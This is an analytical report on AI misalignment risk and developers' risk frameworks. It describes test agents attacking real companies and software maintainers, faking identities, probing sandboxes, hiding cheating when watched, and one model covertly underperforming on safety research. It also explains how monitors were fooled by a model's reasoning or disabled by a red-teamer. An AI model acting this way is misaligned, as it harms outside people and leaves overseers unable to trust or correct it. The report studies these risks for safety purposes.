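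The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, which Anthropic originally took as an encouraging sign. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. But if a model that continues once is likely to keep continuing, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. When the researchers gave this model a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target.

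AISI tried to make the facts even clearer by editing the summary that Mythos 5 used as its memory of earlier work (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers added up to 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 added, the model continued the attack in all 25 replays, even though it usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays (12%), though a sample this small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

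Järviniemi and colleagues see this as motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion depends on what would let the model finish its task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument the models made about the maintainer, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5, for example, often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, though many human programmers keep such files.

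A serious weakness of these experiments is that the replays really were simulated, so a model that notices this and attacks anyway hasn't misjudged its surroundings. The replays also start partway through a transcript, so the model inherits a plan that may already be harmful, and other AI models grade most of the results. The results also depend on how questions are worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in only three models. There is strong evidence that reminders and clues often failed to stop Mythos 5. It is much harder to determine whether it really believed its targets were simulated, and a developer trying to predict its behaviour may not need to know.

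### Rates of misconduct in controlled tests

After the incidents, AISI and Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises to see how often models would do something similar. AISI used 100 scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic counted runs with any severely harmful action, which also included faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

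| Model | Attempted delivery, Järviniemi and colleagues | Any severely harmful action, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 did worst of the four in both tests, but the rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. Part of the gap comes from the broader definition, and part may come from Anthropic's automated tester, which tries to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates, and adds that in every harmful run in its test, the model correctly thought the situation was fake in some way.

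Anthropic also simulated ordinary programming tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Mythos 5 tried this in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Sonnet 4.6 tried it in 70%, but took severely harmful actions in only 27% of the hacking exercises, so a model's rank depends on the task. Newer models may behave better partly because they recognize that they are being tested. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the fall in attacks came from better alignment.

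The eight Anthropic and OpenAI models that AISI tested attempted delivery in between 0% and 60% of runs, depending on the model, so a single rate for "AI agents" would mean little. The lowest rates are based on very few events. Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs, but even if the runs were independent, its true rate could be as high as 1% by the rule of three. Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% comes from one attempt in 300 runs.

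Repeating the same 100 scenarios would make these rates more precise, but a developer would learn little about new scenarios. If real tasks did resemble the ones tested, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 attempted attacks in a million tasks.

### Configuration faults or a worse tail

One can read the incidents as a handful of badly run tests. The agents had instructions to hack something, their usual safeguards were off, and many had tasks that were broken or nearly impossible. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond finishing the exercise, and its standard filters against hacking would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said people had lumped together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while Anthropic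 connected its agents to outside systems by accident and AISI did so deliberately. In Martin's view, the cases had in common that nobody was monitoring the tests. If this reading is right, better isolation and monitoring should prevent most repeats.

The incidents can also be read as early, fairly mild examples of something that could get much worse. A configuration error explains how an agent reached the internet, but not why it then created false identities. AISI's case is the hardest to dismiss as an accident because, although some of its agents had misconfigured instructions, AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly. Recklessness also occurred outside hacking exercises, when Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox during ordinary programming work.

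Later Claude models attacked less often, though this may be because they recognised that they were being evaluated. OpenAI's models attacked more often. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the rate in AISI's simulations rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested before its public release. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its rate against real targets could be quite different. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, the main reason in their written reasoning was usually a practical obstacle, such as failing to open an account. A more capable model would get past more of those obstacles, so it could attack more often even if its inclination to attack stayed the same.

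Monitoring would help, but a monitor can make the same mistake as the model it watches. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcript in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic says newer monitors that can halt a run caught the behaviour reliably. It calls the incidents "valuable warning shots" and cites the difficulty of testing for such behaviour as one reason to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

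Blaming the incidents on configuration seems right about how the agents got their opportunities, but it seems to understate how worrying their behavior was once they had them. The limited damage so far is weak evidence that extreme losses are unlikely, because so short a record would probably contain none even if the distribution of losses had a fat tail. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to look beyond the damage done and establish whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse under other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause in training.

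## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web. Two weeks earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had attacked real companies during tests. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) gives the new rating and supports it with a formula and eight numbered claims, so outsiders can check which steps the rating depends on.

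### The policy behind the report

Anthropic writes its risk reports under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk as its models improve. The first appeared in February, also as *Risk Report* (2026), and Anthropic expected to publish a new one every three to six months. The system card released with each new model mostly assesses what that model can do. A risk report covers all of Anthropic's models, including those that only its staff can use, and also assesses the company's monitoring, security and other safeguards.

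The August report describes the situation on 15 July, when Anthropic's most capable model was one it calls Model 2. This model is slightly more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't plan to release it.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that Version 3 abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Without that commitment, the reports restrain Anthropic mainly by letting other people read and challenge its reasoning.

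Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, also went through the August report claim by claim. Anthropic had rewritten two of its capability thresholds, the ability levels at which it promises stronger safeguards. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, any leading developer will change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects a developer to act if a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed a threshold. The policy also lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, request an outside review of a risk report, but the Trust hadn't requested one for this report.

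### A formula for misalignment risk

Anthropic applies the term "misaligned" to individual computations rather than whole models. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. A computation can be misaligned even if nobody can observe it.

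The report doesn't cover harm from an AI's honest mistakes. Thezvi cites a problem with this exclusion that the AI safety researcher Nate Soares raised. An AI could carelessly launch a group of subordinate agents that turns out to be misaligned, without any misaligned computation of its own. Thezvi thinks most of the harm in OpenAI's July incident was incidental in this way, and wishes the report had covered such harm.

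Anthropic defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that its safeguards fail to prevent. It considers eight pathways to such harm. A model could hold back effort on safety research, or deliberately undermine particular projects. It could plant weaknesses in code for a future model to exploit, or poison the data used to train that model. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside Anthropic without authorisation. It could also undermine research at another large AI developer or decisions in a major government.

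Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of misalignment that arise by accident and cause harm through one of these pathways. Known misalignment is any form the company has reason to believe its models have. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across a broad range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for the tests to miss.

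For each kind, let P be the probability that it occurs, H the expected harm if it does, and U the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total is

R = (P × H × U for known misalignment)
 + (P × H × U for unknown pervasive misalignment)
 + (P × H × U for unknown context-dependent misalignment)

Anthropic rates most of these terms in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability (P) | Harm if it occurs (H) | Fraction unprevented (U) |
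|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low together with harm (Claim 4) | Low together with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Thezvi calls the formula an accounting identity. Any misalignment is either known or unknown, and either pervasive or not, so the split can't be wrong. The formula is useful only if someone can estimate its terms.

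### Why so much depends on Claim 1

Claim 1 is not in the table because it isn't about any single term. It is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to assess and control them. If that is true, severe misalignment would probably leave traces, so Anthropic can treat the absence of traces as evidence against severe misalignment.

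How strong that evidence is depends on how likely the checks are to find a problem. If p is the probability of severe misalignment before the checks and d is the chance that they would reveal it, the probability after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose the probability of severe misalignment is 5% before any checks. If the checks would reveal it 95% of the time, a clean result lowers that probability to about 0.26%. If the model can hide its misalignment well enough to cut the detection rate to 20%, the same result lowers the probability only to about 4%. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

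The evidence for Claim 1 is that the models did badly on tests of their ability to reason without writing it down, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions and misbehave selectively. Thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but is sceptical of this evidence, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and hide them. Anthropic lists the same possibility as the first limitation of its argument.

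Comparing each model with earlier, weaker ones is one way to avoid this circularity. Anthropic's February report cited the continuity between Claude Opus 4.6 and past models as evidence against deception that would undermine its tests. This works as long as abilities grow gradually, but the second limitation Anthropic lists is that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Thezvi thinks behaviour is likely to change suddenly even if abilities grow smoothly, because a model that understands the consequences of getting caught has no reason to try a strategy until it expects to succeed, which may be well after it becomes capable of trying.

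Another way is to have a person play the misaligned model. METR (2026) placed a researcher inside Anthropic for several weeks to attack the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same because they plan in written reasoning that the monitors can read. This supports Claim 1, but only while models need to write down their plans.

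### The other seven claims

Claim 2 is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic has seen its models behave badly but believes they were trying to complete their tasks, however recklessly, and has found no sign of covert misalignment. But sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, is hard to detect. When Anthropic published the report, it also hadn't reviewed the transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's test, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. It published its assessment of them ten weeks later.

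Claim 3 is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four arguments for this and describes their strength as follows:

| Argument | What it suggests about such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Earlier, similar models did not show it | Unlikely |
| Models that Anthropic deliberately trained to misbehave did so in obvious ways | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training of the current models probably did not produce it | Somewhat unlikely |
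| The alignment assessment did not find it | Unlikely |

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four arguments could support alone. That is reasonable if the arguments are independent, since several moderately good pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. But they all assume that severe misalignment would be visible, so all four depend on Claim 1.

Suppose the probability of severe misalignment starts at one in ten, and each argument cuts the odds by a factor of three. Four independent arguments cut them by a factor of 81, leaving a probability of about one in 730. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model could hide from all four kinds of check at once. The four arguments together then cut the odds by a factor of only nine, leaving a probability of about one in 82. A fifth argument of the same kind would hardly change this, just as a fourth safeguard hardly helps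 when one fault can disable them all.

The individual arguments have weaknesses too. Anthropic says the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made it less confident that severe misalignment needs deliberate training. The alignment assessment loses value if training nudges a model towards whatever the assessment measures, a concern raised in Claude's review of the argument, which Anthropic included in the report. The evidence about a new model may also come from a different version of it. Before staff widely used Model 2, Anthropic held a shorter review that relied mostly or entirely on evidence from earlier snapshots of the model, and then started with a limited deployment in better-controlled settings.

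Claim 4 is that the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low. Anthropic is less confident here, because tests are more likely to miss behaviour that appears only in special conditions. It relies on weaker versions of its arguments for Claim 3, and adds that a model would need to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, which current models aren't capable enough to do. Thezvi thinks the claim is probably true but rests mostly on Anthropic's general experience. Thezvi also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, since a model might be misaligned whenever it is confident nobody is testing it.

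Claim 5 is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. For harm that Anthropic could still reverse, the argument is a chain. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them would take place where Anthropic is monitoring, the monitors would catch at least one, and Anthropic would then respond in time. If the monitors catch each attempt with an independent probability c, the chance of catching at least one in k attempts is

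1 − (1 − c)^k

The value of c varies greatly across Anthropic's systems. According to Thezvi's summary of the report, one monitor checks all the replies with extended reasoning that most staff get through the most common agent tools. Another checks a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents. Anthropic samples only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that involves tools. If a model makes ten attempts, there is a 94% chance that a monitor will check at least one of them where Anthropic samples a quarter of actions, but only a 2% chance where it samples 0.2%.

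Monitors can examine an attempt and still miss it. After the first monitors flag something, a filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine problems. Researchers then read about 50 flagged records a week. Thezvi would be less worried if the misses were random, because a model that makes every attempt in the same blind spot could fail to trigger an alarm any number of times. The chain of reasoning also doesn't apply to irreversible harm, for which one attempt may be enough. Anthropic argues that it would probably detect and stop a model that escaped or ran without authorisation, but thezvi finds the argument about escapes unconvincing.

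Claim 6 concerns the same safeguards when misalignment is pervasive and unknown. Anthropic says only that they are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the threats well enough. Thezvi considers the list useful but objects to treating it as a stand-in for everything that could go wrong. Anthropic wrote the list and then prepared a response to each item, so its success with those eight is weak evidence of how it would handle a threat it hadn't thought of.

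Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Anthropic argues that it would be difficult to plant a capable hidden flaw without being detected, and that few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. Thezvi replies that someone might plant a flaw for a smaller purpose and accidentally cause a much larger disaster.

### When the factors depend on one another

Thezvi disagrees with Claim 6. If pervasive misalignment exists and Anthropic doesn't know about it, the model has already got past the alignment assessment. A model that can do that is more likely than most to get past the monitors too.

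An invented example shows how much this can matter. Of 10,000 models, 100 are severely misaligned, 80 of them clumsy and 20 stealthy. The assessment before release misses 10% of the clumsy models and 90% of the stealthy ones, and the monitors later miss the same percentages.

| | Clumsy | Stealthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely misaligned models | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Models that pass the assessment | 8 | 18 | 26 |
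| Models that also get past the monitors | 0.8 | 16.2 | 17 |

Measuring the two safeguards separately and multiplying the results underestimates how many misaligned models get past both. The assessment leaves 26 misaligned models in 10,000 undetected, and the monitors miss 26% of misaligned models when tested on all 100. Multiplying these gives about 7 in 10,000, but the table shows 17 in 10,000. The product is too low because it applies the monitors' average miss rate to the models the assessment missed, and stealthy models are far more common in that group than among misaligned models overall.

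The gap widens if stealthy models are also more capable and so do more damage. If each stealthy model that gets through does ten times as much harm as a clumsy one, using separate averages for probability, harm and monitoring understates the expected harm by a factor of almost nine.

The formula is still correct if each factor accounts for the ones before it. In this example, the analyst needs the monitors' failure rate on models that have passed the assessment, which is 65% rather than 26%. Developers can't measure that rate directly, because they can't build a test set from problems they have failed to notice. They can train a model to evade the assessment and then try the monitors on it, but that tests only the forms of evasion they thought of.

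Anthropic allows for some of this by giving pervasive misalignment its own claim about safeguards, which it words more weakly than Claim 5. The claim has some basis, since monitors and thousands of hours of ordinary use may reveal something that a short assessment missed. In the example, they stop 9 of the 26 models. But they fail 65% of the time, so nearly all of the reassurance about pervasive misalignment has to come from Claim 3.

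### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated this risk or a closely related one since October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) practised the method on models the company had already released, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

| Date | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
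| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

The models' limitations were an important part of the early case for low risk. In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) found them strongly reassuring about harm that would require a model to work reliably for a long time without being detected. That reassurance weakens as models become able to do long tasks. In April, Anthropic still rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but said for the first time that it was higher than before.

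The ratings don't all cover the same kinds of harm. In February, Anthropic's definition of sabotage included harm that a model caused inadvertently, such as through innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. By April, Anthropic had excluded honest mistakes, and the August report excludes them too. The later ratings are higher even though they cover fewer kinds of harm.

In August, Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported a risk rating of "very low". It chose "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain, and described this as caution. But if risk means expected harm, the estimate should include uncertainty about the argument from the start, as in the formula from Ord and colleagues. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000 if the argument is sound and one in 100 if it is flawed. With a 1% probability of a flaw, the total chance is about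 2 in 10,000. If the incidents raise that probability to 5%, the total triples to about 6 in 10,000, even though the argument itself hasn't changed.

Thezvi agrees that doubt about the argument would justify a rating of "low" even for someone who accepted every claim, but is inclined to call the risk "medium". Thezvi also points out that the claims alone rule out "very low", because Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

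#### What the words mean

Thezvi notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. In one version of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that alignment risk "remains" low, while an otherwise identical sentence in another version has it as very low. Without definitions, readers can't tell whether the difference is large or trivial.

In the February report, Anthropic was concerned about sabotage that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and a footnote gives a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example. A 50% increase would raise a likelihood of 4% to 6%. The footnote's figure describes how bad successful sabotage would be, not how probable it is. Someone could sincerely call a sabotage probability of one in 1,000 or one in 20 "low", but in this example the first would add one in 50,000 to the chance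 of catastrophe and the second would add one in 1,000.

Anthropic's report distinguishes marginal risk from absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

Marginal and absolute risk can differ greatly for misuse. If five companies offer equally helpful models to someone building a weapon, taking one model away changes little, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk near zero while the absolute risk is high. A developer that reports only marginal risk may therefore leave out most of the danger from misuse. The two measures are closer for misalignment, because one company's safe model doesn't stop another company's model from escaping. If each of five developers had an independent 1% chance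 of causing a catastrophe, the absolute risk would be about 4.9%, and each developer's marginal risk would be just under 1%. Anthropic decided to assess both marginal and absolute risk, which thezvi welcomes.

### What outside reviewers could check

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about misalignment since the 2025 pilot report. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions, so METR could see what the public version left out. In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of the report on Opus 4.6 because Anthropic revised it during the process. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence in the later version "generally clearly represented" but wanted further analysis in some places.

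METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, was a trial assessment of the risk that AI agents would operate without authorisation inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered four weeks from mid-February. Comparing developers in this way is useful because the pathways in Anthropic's report include harm at other developers, and Anthropic may know little about their safeguards.

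The review of the August report's misalignment argument was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions during that process. In Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

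Reviewers who have only the report can test whether its conclusions follow from the evidence, but they have to take the evidence on trust. For example, they could notice that Claim 3 relies on Claim 1, but they couldn't check whether the monitors work as described. METR's earlier test inside Anthropic was better suited to that question. Anthropic has announced greater access for independent evaluators, and METR now expects different terms for future reviews.

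METR (2026) was similarly split on the February report's section about automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied on that evidence alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August version, METR judged that the risk was low but that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

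METR agreed with the rating in the February section for reasons Anthropic didn't give. It cited its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. Separate grounds for the same conclusion are reassuring, but METR's depend on what the models can't yet do.

In the April update, Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected any coherent misalignment in Mythos Preview. Redwood Research questioned the assessment's reliability but didn't consider the problem critical yet, because models at Mythos Preview's level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the assessment found. If so, the low risk rating came mainly from a prior belief about what such models could do, and a more capable model would weaken that belief without improving the assessment.

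### Models that recognise tests

The third limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and the fourth is that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessment. Thezvi thinks evaluation awareness could undermine it a good deal, and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned, because such a model has the most to gain from behaving well in a test.

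An experiment in the August report shows how training can produce this problem. Anthropic took an early snapshot of Opus 4.8 and trained it to pursue reward, the score that a model receives during training, by whatever means worked. The model then cheated more than before on a set of impossible coding tasks. When Anthropic presented the same tasks as an evaluation of cheating, the model cheated significantly less, and often reasoned that honesty was the expected behavior. Before this training, presenting the tasks that way had made no significant difference. When told that someone would check for cheating, the trained model often tried to hide it. It still seemed well behaved in settings with no reward or grader. Anthropic deliberately tried to create a reward-seeking model, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in ordinary models. But a developer that relied on openly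 labelled tests would have underestimated how much this model cheated.

Newer models often recognise tests. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If only the other 4% show how the model behaves when it isn't thinking about tests, 1,000 clean results contain about 40 useful ones. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 7.5%.

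That is close to a worst case, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, but not the absolute worst, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Help Net Security reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that the model used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the model's risk as low, but said that its frequent suspicion of tests made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

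### Poor work that nobody notices

The first of Anthropic's eight pathways, in which a model quietly holds back on safety research, now has a real example. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and made up obstacles without telling the staff it was working for. OpenAI gave the model matching coding tasks with different stated purposes. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was safety research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

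This evidence is about OpenAI's model, and Claude may behave differently, but it bears on two of Anthropic's claims. Anthropic's case relies heavily on monitors detecting such behaviour, and OpenAI's monitors missed most of it. Anthropic also argues, as part of Claim 5, that sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that Anthropic would have a chance of catching it. Thezvi had already objected that this argument works better for conscious sandbagging than for a lack of motivation. OpenAI linked the poor work to the model's ethical doubts and found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning (training by reward), but did not identify the exact cause.

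Some of those doubts were reasonable. Many of the tasks involved things like teaching a model to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks that openly refusing them would arguably have been right. A hidden refusal is worse than losing one result to an open refusal, because it can leave a developer believing that a safety method doesn't work when the model never properly tried it.

Counting suspicious transcripts is a poor way to find this kind of underperformance. GPT-6 Astra failed on most items whatever their stated purpose, so no single failure would have stood out. A developer would need to have suspected that the stated purpose mattered, and then to grade nearly 500 items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 16% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level.

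## Capability thresholds and safety margins at OpenAI, at Google DeepMind and in law

In its risk report, Anthropic tries to judge how likely a catastrophe is. OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly test whether their models have reached capability thresholds set in advance, which is easier to check. Anthropic's policy also has thresholds, alongside its risk ratings. While a model is below every threshold, the developer assumes it can't contribute much to a disaster, and so doesn't have to estimate the probability of one. This approach depends on the developer noticing in time that a model is about to cross a threshold.

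### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The thresholds for self-improvement depend on how much models speed up research. The table paraphrases the thresholds for the other two.

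| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of operationally relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |

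To get on this list, a risk must be measurable and meet other criteria. OpenAI keeps sandbagging, self-replication and undermining safeguards on a separate list of abilities it is still researching, partly because it can't yet test for some of them rigorously. A danger can therefore lack a threshold because nobody knows how to measure it rigorously.

A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, since it might do severe damage without being released. In both cases the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff list the ways the planned deployment could lead to that harm, match safeguards to each, and choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what target it must meet. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation,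 and senior management decides. OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk may remain. It allows itself to lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. It can do so only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and its own safeguards stay stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability level. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose them. For the High level in biology, the threshold is usually the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On virology troubleshooting, that score is 31%, and Astra scored 56%. Astra passed three of the four thresholds for High, but it passed one of them only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, to avoid treating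 a model's unwillingness to answer as inability.

The marks for Critical are much less certain. In these three tests, a model has to predict the results of laboratory experiments, as a stand-in for the ability to design something dangerous.

| What the model predicts | Mark for Critical | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells package properly | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
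| How mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

OpenAI based the last two marks on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says setting them was difficult. No experiment links a score of 0.60 to the ability to make a new pathogen, so although Astra's distance from the mark is a precise number, the mark itself is a guess about where the danger begins.

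### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, works much the same way. A Critical Capability Level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. The company has defined such levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation and for automated AI research. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less severe harm. One covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google DeepMind can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

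Some of these levels still depend on probability. For example, a model reaches the biological level when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Applying that definition requires at least a rough estimate of the harm's likelihood and size. Google DeepMind publishes neither, and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

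Google DeepMind's main protection against surprise is the early-warning test. For each critical level, the company sets an alert threshold that a model is meant to cross before it could reach the critical level without another full assessment. The gap between the threshold and the critical level is a safety margin, which the company calls a safety buffer. When a model crosses the threshold, staff and outside experts assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response.

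The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, in May 2024, aimed for tests with every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. Version 3.1 has no fixed interval. The company does a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions if they are materially more capable in a way that could undermine the case for accepting the risk. It may test more often, or move the alert, if progress speeds up. It may also reset the alert after a model has set it off, if staff conclude the model is still far from the critical level. Resetting it is sensible when the original alert was too cautious, but it means the alert depends on the same judgement it is supposed to check. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tracked levels but finds that the framework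 still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### How wide the margin has to be

If a model becomes dangerous only once outsiders have access, a developer that tests every model before release does not need a safety margin to catch a sudden gain in ability, because it can delay the launch. The margin matters when some versions skip the full tests, when better tools make a model more capable after release, or when a model is already dangerous inside the company. All three happen in practice. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get out of a model, and its Critical level exists because a model can be dangerous during development.

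If ability grows steadily, the margin has to cover the growth between tests, the growth while the developer puts safeguards in place, and the amount by which the test understates ability:

margin = growth per month × (months between tests + months to respond) + test error

Suppose a test runs from 0 to 100 and danger begins at a true ability of 60. Models gain 3 points a month, the developer tests every three months and needs two months to respond, and the test can read 5 points too low. The safety margin is 3 × (3 + 2) + 5, or 20 points, so the alert should be set at 40. In the worst case, a model scores just under 40 when its true ability is just under 45. Three months later its ability is just under 54, the test reads just under 49 and the alert goes off. The safeguards are ready two months after that, just before the model reaches 60.

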